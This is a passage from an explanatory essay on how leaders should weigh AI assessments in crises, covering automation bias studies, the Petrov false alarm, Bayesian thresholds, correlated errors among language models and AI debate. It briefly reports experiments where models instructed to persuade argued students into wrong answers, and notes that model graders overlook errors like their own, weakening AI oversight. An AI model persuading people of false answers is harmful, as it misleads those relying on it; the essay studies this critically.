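Feedback taught students to distrust a bad assistant, but it also made them more vulnerable to a good one that suddenly failed. The 67% who gave up a correct answer had good reason to trust the assistant again, because it had been right four times, including twice when they had confidently disagreed with it. A president who has received four good forecasts from a model could make the same mistake on the fifth.

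In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. People adopted the model's answer 83% of the time and the human advisers' answer 65% of the time. In the final disagreement, people sided with an AI adviser 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reliance on the AI usually began high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, whereas the researchers had expected people to begin sceptical and let the AI earn their trust.

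The researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to say false things, instructions an ordinary assistant would not get. Nothing important depended on the answers, so the exact percentages are unlikely to apply to a cabinet meeting. But a model that is wrong by accident can also argue fluently, and a minister may know less about a foreign army than these students knew about physics.

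### Which remedies work

Explanations can help people judge advice, but they also make bad advice more convincing. In the experiment with 420 students, the assistant persuaded 42% of them to accept its wrong final answer when it could argue, and only 17% when it just stated the answer. Its arguments did help in the earlier conversations, where students without feedback accepted 81% of its correct positions and 48% of its false ones. When it only stated its answers, they were no better at telling which were true. An explanation is most useful to someone who knows enough to find a flaw in it, so a leader may do better to have a specialist examine the model's reasoning than to read it alone.

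Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs made users check the machine's output for themselves. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

Displaying a model's confidence can help if that confidence is informative. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote a model's explanations so that their wording matched its internal probability of being right, and people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The questions in that study had known answers, but when the question is whether a ruler is bluffing, nobody may know if the model's probability is informative enough to display. The West Point results suggest that conscientious readers will act on it anyway.

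Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Together, these reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people disliked the designs that worked best. Deciding first is also far from complete protection, since every student in the study by Jones and colleagues had done so. It may also harden the views of a leader who already tends to dismiss advice. A more dependable benefit is that, if leaders write down their first judgment, colleagues can see how far the AI moved them and ask why.

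Skitka tested training in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Those who received the normal instructions followed 3.84 of the six wrong prompts on average. Students taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59, about a third fewer. Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying "Verify" beside each one produced a significant improvement. None of these measures reduced errors of omission.

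A warning label on an AI briefing may therefore do little, and a leader who has taken a course may still follow many wrong recommendations. Errors of omission are especially hard to prevent because nothing prompts the leader to check. It might help to set aside time to read a few reports that the AI did not select before reading the ones it selected.

Practice with feedback is more promising, although no one seems to have tested it on leaders. Staff could give a minister AI assessments of obscure past crises and reveal what happened after each decision. The exercise should include good and bad advice in realistic proportions, because a minister who sees mostly errors may learn to reject everything. Staff should repeat the exercise as models improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate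 machines than with ones whose accuracy varied.

Evidence on accountability is mixed. In one experiment with airline pilots, making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Leaders already expect to answer for disasters, but they may not expect anyone to ask what they checked when a decision turns out well.

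Answering such questions requires a record made at the time of the decision. The pilots in the accountability experiment often remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. A leader could make the same honest mistake when explaining why an AI warning had seemed convincing.

### Stanislav Petrov and the well-founded override

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet command centre south of Moscow. A siren sounded, and a new satellite system, Oko, reported five incoming American missiles (Matey-Coste, *Happy Stanislav Petrov Day*, 2026). The system rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Relations between the two countries were very tense, and many Soviet leaders believed the United States might strike first. Petrov defied protocol and treated the alert as false (i24NEWS, *The Soviet officer who disobeyed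 orders and prevented nuclear war*, 2026).

Petrov had good reasons to doubt this particular warning. An article from the Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, attributes his decision to his understanding of how Oko worked and how it could fail. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Oko's "highest reliability" rating for the warning added little evidence because Oko itself might have been faulty.

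A calculation with invented figures shows why these reasons mattered. Suppose the chance of an American strike that night was 1 in 10,000, the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000, and Oko was certain to detect a real strike. The alarm would raise the probability of an attack to about 9%. If a fault was 20 times as likely as a real strike to appear as just five missiles, seeing only five would lower the probability to about 0.5%. The lack of radar confirmation would lower it further, but only once the missiles should have been close enough for the radar to detect.

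A well-founded override therefore needs evidence that would be more likely if the machine were wrong than if it were right. "Computers make mistakes" fails this test because it applies equally to every alarm. So does a leader's feeling that the enemy would never attack, unless something about the present case supports it. It helps to ask anyone who wants to overrule an AI assessment what would have made them accept it. Petrov would presumably have accepted the alarm if it had shown hundreds of missiles or if radar had confirmed it.

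Even good reasons can leave a lot of doubt. Petrov said years later that he had never been certain and had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even. The Vincennes crew also believed they had good reasons for their judgment. People remember Petrov as a model of human oversight partly because he turned out to be right, and they would remember an officer who overrode a true warning for similar reasons very differently.

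His success also shows little about how well he would have judged other alarms, because an officer who dismissed every warning would have made the same decision that night. Commanders could tell good judgment from stubbornness only by testing officers on both real and false warnings in realistic exercises, since an officer who rejects 19 of 20 false alarms might also reject 19 of 20 real ones.

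## How likely is likely enough to act

Stanislav Petrov thought there was about a 50% chance that the missile warning was real, yet he did not report an attack. A 50% chance is enough to justify some actions but far too low for others, depending on how much harm each possible mistake would do. A leader who receives an AI assessment has to judge how likely it is to be true, and then whether that is likely enough to justify the action being considered.

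### From a flag to a probability

The following case is invented, and its figures don't describe the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded in 2026. A navy keeps a list of suspect ships, 2% of which carry weapons parts. An AI model that studies the ships' papers and movements flags 90% of the ships that carry parts and 5% of those that don't. The model has just flagged a ship, and an admiral must decide whether to board it.

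It is tempting to think that the ship is 90% likely to be guilty. But 90% is how often the AI flags a guilty ship, and the admiral needs to know how often a flagged ship is guilty. Of 1,000 suspect ships, 20 carry parts and the AI flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 innocent ships. Only 18 of the 67 flagged ships carry parts, or 27%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

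P(parts | flag) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

The flag is strong evidence, since it multiplies the probability that the ship is carrying parts by 13. That probability is still low because few suspect ships carry them. If 20% of suspect ships did, the same flag would raise the probability to 82%.

People often ignore base rates. *CogBias* (2026), a study of reasoning errors in language models, traces this finding to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who reported in 1973 that people judge likelihood by how closely a case resembles a type. It also cites research in which people and models made this mistake less often when they worked with counts, such as 18 ships out of 67, instead of percentages.

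Language models are unreliable at this kind of updating too. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise their beliefs during a conversation. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models come fairly close to the rule but deviate from it in predictable ways, even when told to follow it. The two models in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) used base rates quite accurately when asked to reason about doctors and nurses, but then judged a person who had done the same to be incompetent and immoral. That scenario involved social stereotypes, so the models might not object to base rates for ships, but staff who ask a model to review an analyst's reasoning should watch for unfair criticism of base rates. It is safest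 to get the three inputs separately and multiply them in a spreadsheet.

Staff also have to know whether the model's figure already includes the base rate. If its 27% probability allows for the rarity of weapons parts, an officer who adjusts it for the base rate will count that rarity twice.

The inputs are uncertain as well. Suppose the 5% false-alarm rate came from a test in which the AI flagged five of 100 innocent ships. The true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, which would put the probability that the flagged ship is guilty anywhere from 48% down to 14%.

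### The action threshold

Let F be the cost of acting on a false report, here boarding an innocent ship, and M the cost of ignoring a true one. Both are measured against the right decision, so boarding a guilty ship and letting an innocent one pass count as zero. If the ship carries parts with probability p, boarding has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and letting it pass has an expected cost of pM. Boarding is better when:

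(1 − p)F < pM, which means p > F/(F + M)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill.

Suppose the ship belongs to a nuclear power that would react angrily to a mistaken boarding, and the buyer could easily get the parts elsewhere. The admiral's staff set F at 50 and M at 10. Now suppose instead that the ship's own government has agreed to inspections, and the buyer needs these parts to finish a weapon. The staff then set F at 10 and M at 50.

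| | F = 50, M = 10 | F = 10, M = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Action threshold | 83% | 17% |
| Expected cost of boarding | 36.6 | 7.3 |
| Expected cost of letting the ship pass | 2.7 | 13.4 |
| Better choice | Let it pass | Board |

The AI assessment, its accuracy and the 27% probability are the same in both cases, but the admiral should act only in the second because the harms from a wrong decision are different. Inaction is the more dangerous choice there, even though the ship is probably innocent and people often call inaction cautious.

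The US and Israel disagreed in a similar way in 2007 over Syria's al-Kibar reactor, which the CIA had linked to a weapons programme with only low confidence. President Bush wrote in his memoir that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would create "severe blowback", according to Ynetnews, and he preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, was less troubled by the thin evidence. According to a book excerpt in The Jerusalem Post, he argued that a secretive Syrian research centre might be hiding the weapons work, and that the reactor threatened Israel's existence in any case.

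Suppose both leaders put the chance of a weapons programme at 80%. Striking would then be the better choice for anyone who thought a mistaken strike was less than four times as bad as mistakenly holding back. Olmert could easily have thought so. Bush had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that did not exist, and a second mistake might have harmed the United States far more than a mistaken strike would have harmed Israel. The two men could therefore have agreed entirely about the intelligence and still disagreed about whether to strike.

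### What waiting is worth

Suppose an inspector could find out for certain what the ship carries before the admiral decides whether to board it or let it pass. The admiral would then make neither mistake, and the only cost would be the delay. With the first set of costs, the better immediate choice is to let the ship pass, at an expected cost of 2.7, so the check is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. With the second set, the probability is high enough to justify boarding immediately, but boarding has an expected cost of 7.3, so the check is still worthwhile if the delay costs less than 7.3.

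*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) divides a doctor's choices in the same way. The doctor does nothing below one threshold, treats at once above another, and orders a test in between. With the first set of costs and a conclusive check that costs 1, the admiral should ignore ships below 10% (where 10p = 1), board at once above 98% (where 50(1 − p) = 1), and check those in between, including the flagged ship at 27%.

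An inconclusive check can also help, but only if some possible result would change the decision. A book from the National Academies Press describes a patient whose chance of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. If the doctor would treat at 76%, the test is pointless. For the ship, a result would have to be nearly 14 times as likely from a guilty ship as from an innocent one to raise the probability from 27% to 83%. A blurred photograph of some crates would probably not be enough.

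Economists worked out a general version of this argument in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed decisions about developing natural areas. If a government clears an old redwood forest and later discovers that the forest was more valuable than the timber, it cannot restore the forest. If it waits, it can still clear the forest later. Clearing it now therefore gives up the chance to decide with better information. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion using the example of a ring road through public forests around Paris. Planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't particularly dislike risk.

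Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of waiting in a form equivalent to this:

Value of waiting = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

D and P are the future benefits of developing and preserving the forest, and E is the expected value. The first term is the expected benefit if the government learns which option is better before choosing, and the second is the expected benefit if it chooses beforehand using averages. The difference is never negative, because the government can always ignore what it learns. The admiral's 2.7 is the same quantity expressed as a loss.

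The formula leaves out any losses from the delay itself, and the value of waiting falls to zero if the government will learn nothing in the meantime. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* states that delay gains nothing if ignorance cannot be resolved. A president who postpones a decision for a week to be surer of a rival's intentions should be able to name what information might arrive during that week.

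Waiting can also destroy options. Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) shows how finely balanced the choice between acting and waiting can be. In his example, a policy to end some pollution has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion and expected benefits of $2.5 billion. In ten years the government will learn whether the pollution is more or less harmful than it now seems, and waiting for this information is better by $87 million than adopting the policy now. But if the pollution disappears from the environment half as fast, more of the damage is permanent, and acting at once is better by $162 million.

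The admiral faces the same problem if the ship might reach port and unload before the inspector finishes. With the second set of costs, letting the ship escape costs 50 if it is carrying parts. If it has a 30% chance of reaching port, waiting has an expected cost of about 4 (0.27 × 0.3 × 50), compared with 7.3 for boarding now. If that chance is above about 54%, the admiral should board at once. With the first set of costs, the admiral would have let the ship go without an inspection, so a free check is worth waiting for even if the ship might reach port first.

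Destroying Syria's Al-Kibar reactor had a deadline of this kind. American officials said in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) that Syria could have started the reactor at any time, although it probably needed weeks or months of testing first. An attack on a running reactor could have spread radioactive material, so the chance to destroy it safely could have passed years before Syria had a bomb.

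Sunstein (2008) argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that acting and waiting often both cause irreversible losses. Arrow and Fisher's result is therefore a reason to take lost options into account, but it supports delay only when acting would close off more valuable options than waiting would.

### Costs that are hard to count

Many people will object that nobody can put a number on a war. Sunstein argues that some losses differ from others in kind. People who mourn an extinct species do not see its loss as equivalent to a sum of money, even though they would not pay an unlimited amount to save it. The same is surely true of people who mourn a destroyed city.

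Setting the threshold takes less information than it seems to, however, because it depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other. At a probability of 27%, boarding is the better choice if missing a real shipment would be at least 2.7 times as bad as boarding an innocent ship. The admiral does not have to put a number on the harm from either mistake, and may be able to say with confidence that a missed shipment would be much worse than that, or not nearly as bad. The decision is hard only when the admiral thinks the ratio is close to 2.7.

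Very unlikely catastrophes make the threshold even harder to set. Take the second set of costs, under which the admiral should board. Suppose the staff add that a mistaken boarding might start a war, which they score at 1,000,000. If the chance of war is 1 in 100,000, F rises from 10 to 20, the threshold rises to 29%, and the admiral should no longer board. But a missed shipment might also start a war. If that chance is also 1 in 100,000, M rises from 50 to 60, the threshold falls to 25%, and boarding is the better choice again. If the chance of war after a mistaken boarding is instead 1 in 1,000, the threshold rises to about 94%.

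Nobody can reliably distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000 in such a case, and the argument behind so small an estimate may be more likely to be flawed than the event is to happen. Even physicists' estimates can vary enormously. *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters* discusses strangelets, hypothetical particles that might turn the Earth into a dense ball of strange matter. Scientists' upper limits on the yearly chance of this ranged from 0.002% to 0.0000000002%, so an expected loss calculated from the highest limit would be ten million times the one calculated from the lowest.

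Leaving such risks out of the calculation would treat them as zero, which is also a guess. Staff can calculate without them first, then add comparable catastrophes to both sides. If the answer keeps changing, as it does for the ship, staff should tell the leader that the AI's 27% does not settle the decision, which depends on a judgment about the chance of war.

Leaders can also adjust the costs to get the answer they want. An admiral who is eager to board can look at the AI's 27% estimate and then declare that a missed shipment would be three times as bad as a mistaken boarding, which sets the threshold at 25%. Writing down the ratio before seeing the estimate makes this harder.

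American rules on killing terrorism suspects abroad set a threshold in advance, though in words rather than numbers. President Obama's 2013 guidance, as the Nuhanovic Foundation summarises it, required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. President Trump replaced it in 2017 with standards that also called for near certainty that noncombatants would not be harmed, published as *Trump Admin Standards for Drone Strikes 2017* (2017). He restored those standards in January 2025, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026).

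A review under President Biden found that the operating rules for particular countries had often made an exception for men, Common Dreams (2021) reported, citing The New York Times. The rules required "near certainty" that women and children would not be killed, but only "reasonable certainty" for men. If an AI system had estimated the chance of killing a bystander, the same estimate could have stopped a strike or allowed it, depending on whether the bystander was a man.

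Such rules reflect a choice about whose losses count, which better forecasts cannot settle. Suppose that, of the 50 points in the first version of F, only 3 fall on the admiral's own country and the rest on the ship's crew, its owners and its government. M stays at 10. An admiral who counts everyone's losses has a threshold of 83% and lets the ship pass, while one who counts only compatriots' losses has a threshold of 23% and boards it. An AI model's recommendation to board also depends on whose losses are counted, though the model's answer may not include this. A leader can find out by asking for the probability and the losses separately, with a list of the people who would bear each loss.

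### Expected cost or the worst case

Some leaders would prefer not to rely on probabilities at all when the stakes are very high. In the best-known example, Vice President Dick Cheney said after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of ...". *Worst-Case Scenarios*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the remark from a book by the journalist Ron Suskind.

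Acting on a 1% chance of a threat is the better choice whenever ignoring a real threat would be more than 99 times as bad as acting on a false one. Questioning a few scientists would easily meet that condition. ABC News' *Who's Counting* notes that even a chance below 1% sometimes justifies action. But treating 1% as a certainty means taking any action that would be justified if the threat were known to be real. A government that did this for 100 separate threats, each with a 1% chance of being real, would respond in full to about 99 false ones. If some of those responses were invasions, the policy could cause more deaths than the threats.

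A more careful rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which decision theorists call minimax. With the first set of costs, the worst result of boarding is 50 and the worst result of letting the ship pass is 10, so the admiral should let it pass. With the second set, the admiral should board. At a probability of 27%, minimax and the expected-cost calculation give the same answer in both cases.

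The rules give different answers when the evidence changes. If the probability rose to 95% under the first set of costs, letting the ship pass would have an expected cost of 9.5 and boarding only 2.5, but minimax would still require the admiral to let it pass. Under the second set, minimax would require boarding even if the chance of finding parts were 1 in 1,000. Because minimax doesn't use the probability, a navy that follows it has no use for the AI assessment.

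Minimax ignores the AI's probability estimate, which is a serious weakness if the estimate is good but an advantage if nobody knows whether it is. An adversary who fools the AI, or an official who inflates its estimate, cannot change a decision that does not depend on the estimate. Minimax also addresses a problem with relying on expected loss, which is that a leader cannot average out a catastrophe. A navy that inspects thousands of ships can accept occasional mistakes because its good decisions will make up for them, but a government that loses a nuclear war has no later decisions in which to recover.

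Worst-case rules such as minimax work badly when every option could end in disaster. Sunstein accepts that paying to guard against an unlikely catastrophe can make sense, as insurance does, but argues that anyone who tries to guard against every risk will be paralysed, because doing nothing is risky too. If both boarding the ship and letting it pass could lead to nuclear war, minimax gives no reason to prefer either unless one war would be worse. The decision may then depend on which disaster someone has described more vividly, and a language model can describe either in as much detail as the user likes.

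Expected cost is therefore the better guide when the probabilities have a sound basis and the government could survive a mistake. Worst-case thinking is more useful for ruling out an option that might lead to an irrecoverable disaster when there is a tolerable alternative, especially if the probabilities are mostly guesses. It would have been little help in deciding whether to strike al-Kibar, since Bush could imagine a regional war after a strike and Olmert could imagine a nuclear-armed Syria without one.

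Officials can also combine the two approaches by testing a decision against the whole plausible range of probabilities. Because the false-alarm rate is uncertain, the probability that the flagged ship is carrying parts could be anywhere from 14% to 48%. If the threshold for acting is 83%, the admiral should let the ship pass at any point in that range, and there is no point in arguing further about the AI's accuracy. If the threshold is 17%, the range extends both above and below it, so a better estimate of the false-alarm rate could change the decision. The navy could get one by running the AI on several hundred more ships that it knows to be innocent, but it would have to do so before the AI flags another ship, because there may not be time afterward.

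## Second sources, dissent and delay as checks

In the invented ship case, the admiral could put the chance that the ship was carrying weapons parts at 27% after the AI flagged it. The natural next step is to ask a second adviser. The value of that adviser's answer depends largely on whether they tend to make the same mistakes as the AI.

### What a second source adds

Suppose the navy also has informants in the ports who are as accurate as the AI. They report 90% of the ships that carry parts and 5% of those that don't, and their mistakes have nothing to do with the AI's. Of the 1,000 suspect ships, the AI flagged 18 guilty ones and 49 innocent ones. On average, the informants would also report 16.2 of the 18 and 2.45 of the 49:

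P(parts | AI and informants agree) = 16.2 / (16.2 + 2.45) ≈ 0.87

Now suppose the admiral asks another AI model instead. It has the same overall accuracy, but it learned from much the same shipping records. It repeats 80% of the original model's false alarms and confirms 97% of its true ones, so it flags 39.2 of the 49 innocent ships and 17.46 of the 18 guilty ones:

P(parts | both models agree) = 17.46 / (17.46 + 39.2) ≈ 0.31

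In both cases the admiral hears that two equally accurate sources agree. If a mistaken boarding would do five times as much harm as a missed shipment, boarding is justified only when the probability that the ship is carrying one is above 83%. The informants' report would meet that threshold, but the other model's would not.

The other model is more useful when it disagrees. If it clears the ship, the probability falls from 27% to about 5% (0.54 / (0.54 + 9.8)), but it would clear only 15% of flagged ships.

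Human sources can depend on each other too. If an admiral's informants heard their story from the same dockworker whose message the AI had read, the admiral has only one source. Staff can find this out only by asking what each adviser saw and whether either knew the other's answer.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found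 that more accurate models had more similar errors, in a study of 130 models. This agreement may not come from shared training, since some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, but the cause matters little to a leader because the shared answer is wrong either way.

Newer models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed 17 of the 330 maths problems (5.2%), so voting could not have produced a correct answer to those problems, because no model gave one. That failure rate was about two and a half times what Chen predicted from how often pairs of models failed together.

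Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged how one sentence related to another, for example whether it followed from it or contradicted it. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, the effective number of votes is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 among the nine models, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above about 2.6 (1/0.39). When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. Those people often disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable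 readings.

A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not show which one.

The evidence on forecasting is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all forecasters face the same outcomes, which can make their errors correlate. For example, two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias about the world.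 The models are also old, and Spiro did not measure the correlation for humans on the same questions.

### Choosing models that differ

Asking a different model is better than asking the same one twice. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. On one set of questions, the correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models.

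Choosing models from different developers offers limited protection against shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how often two models accept the same false claim, using both the models' written answers and judgments read from their internal activity. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as how different the models were.

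Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 for written answers. If the admiral's two models had that correlation for both missed shipments and false alarms, their agreement would raise the probability to about 54%, much better than 31% but well short of the informants' 87%.

Choosing models more carefully gives another modest gain. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, selected groups of five models whose responses to unrelated prompts differed most in structure. Majority votes by these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than votes by equally capable groups.

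A navy that can pay for another check should therefore usually get different evidence, such as an inspector's report or a new photograph, before it adds another model. If it can only use models, it can give one the ship's papers and another a record of the ship's movements, so that a forged manifest does not mislead both.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. Staff ask each model in one conversation whether the cargo includes weapons parts, and in another whether it includes none. A model that accepts both claims has made an error. If two models do this, their agreement on either claim is very weak evidence for it. The check cannot catch a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

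### AI models as checkers and debaters

Organisations often use one model to check another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. One grader rated a smaller model from its own family 71% correct and a more capable model from another developer 67%. A model that checks an intelligence brief is likely to miss the errors it would have made itself.

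In a debate, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it on little-known scientific and technological developments. Both studies also tested a single adviser, which argued for the right answer in about half of the sessions.

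| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer changed the minds of about half the people who had been right. Hearing the other side gave some protection. Both studies used two copies of the same model as debaters, so debate can help even when the advisers are not independent. It can help because one copy is instructed to look for faults in the other's argument, but it cannot supply a fact that neither copy has.

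These gains are modest. Judges chose between two answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. One debater always had the right answer, whereas a leader's advisers may all be wrong. Results were mixed when a model replaced the human judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% in one test, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

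### Devil's advocates and red teams

After the 1973 failure, Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's-advocate unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes how the unit's head challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He warned senior officials in writing on 21 and 26 September 2023 that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, and briefed the head of military intelligence on 27 September. His warnings made no difference, and Hamas attacked on 7 October.

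By then the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. Hanauer and Connell doubt that more staff would have changed the leaders' minds. In a book reviewed in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, three Israelis with experience of such work similarly conclude that the unit's effectiveness depends closely on how much the intelligence chief trusts its head. That trust is hard to keep because the job involves unsettling colleagues, who often know more of the details.

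An official who must object to every assessment will object even to correct ones, so a leader can learn only from the official's arguments. An objection from an analyst who usually agrees is itself evidence that the assessment is wrong.

Experiments also suggest that sincere dissent works better than assigned dissent. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier studies found that devil's advocates led to better decisions than expert advice alone. But Nemeth, Brown and Rogers reported in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that people produced more and better solutions when someone in their group really disagreed than when someone was only playing devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three and found that real disagreement did more than an assigned advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that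 supported their favourite option. None of these groups included a prime minister, and a junior official may find it safer to disagree with one when assigned to do so.

A red team plays the adversary instead of criticising the assessment directly. Israel had obtained a Hamas attack plan, which it called Jericho Wall, but its intelligence leaders thought the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities. Hanauer and Connell suggest that analysts could have tested that judgment by acting out the plan in a war game. Analysts might then have learned which preparations to look for, even if the players had still thought an attack unlikely.

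Another method, analysis of competing hypotheses, comes from the CIA veteran Richards Heuer and is meant to counter fixed assumptions. Analysts list several explanations, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and favor the explanation that the evidence contradicts least. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found little benefit from the method. Analysts who had learned it were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of colleagues who used no set method. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts, cut the error by 61%.

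### An AI sceptic

Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff College, propose using an AI as a devil's advocate. Their "Chief Skeptic," described in *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), would present rival explanations, demand probabilities instead of vague assurances, and never tire of disagreeing with the leader when the evidence called for it.

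The proposal for an AI sceptic has no test behind it, and its historical examples are weaker than its proponents suggest. They argue that the sceptic would have demanded an estimate of the probability of disaster before Challenger's last launch, which would have made launching very hard to defend. But NASA's managers already had an estimate, and it was far too low. The proponents also say that the sceptic would have dismantled the case that Iraq had weapons by raising the possibility that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. That possibility deserved consideration, but Robert Jervis argued that better analysis would have done no more than make the intelligence agencies less certain.

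An AI sceptic can also talk a leader out of a correct judgment, as the AI assistants in earlier experiments did with many students. Staff could test for this with 100 old assessments, half of them wrong. Officials would estimate the probability that each assessment was correct before and after reading the sceptic's objections. If their confidence fell by 20 points on both the right and the wrong assessments, the sceptic would have made them more doubtful without helping them tell the two apart. The test should use obscure cases whose outcomes are unknown to the officials and absent from the model's training data.

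A model assigned to challenge a brief also needs the original reports, because it cannot detect from the brief alone that a caveat was removed. If the same model wrote the brief, its critique may rely on the assumption that most needs questioning.

### When an excellent AI recommends what every expert opposes

In 1863 the Union general Ulysses Grant marched his army deep into Confederate territory, without a secure supply line, to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman expected a disaster, but the plan worked. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect advanced AI to put commanders in Sherman's position by recommending plans that look reckless and that nobody can fully explain.

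The main argument for following AI advice that experts reject is that an adviser better than the experts must sometimes disagree with them. Hill and Blair give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which in 2016 played a move that masters first took for a mistake but that proved pivotal. If a leader accepts the AI's advice only when the experts approve, the AI can never improve on their judgment. The experts may all be relying on one outdated assumption, as Israel's analysts did in 1973. Refusing the advice may also be dangerous if a rival is willing to follow its own AI.

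Unlike a war, though, Go has fixed rules and can be replayed, so a program can find out which moves win by playing millions of games. Vicksburg is also a selective example, since plans that looked reckless and failed are seldom cited as reasons to trust genius.

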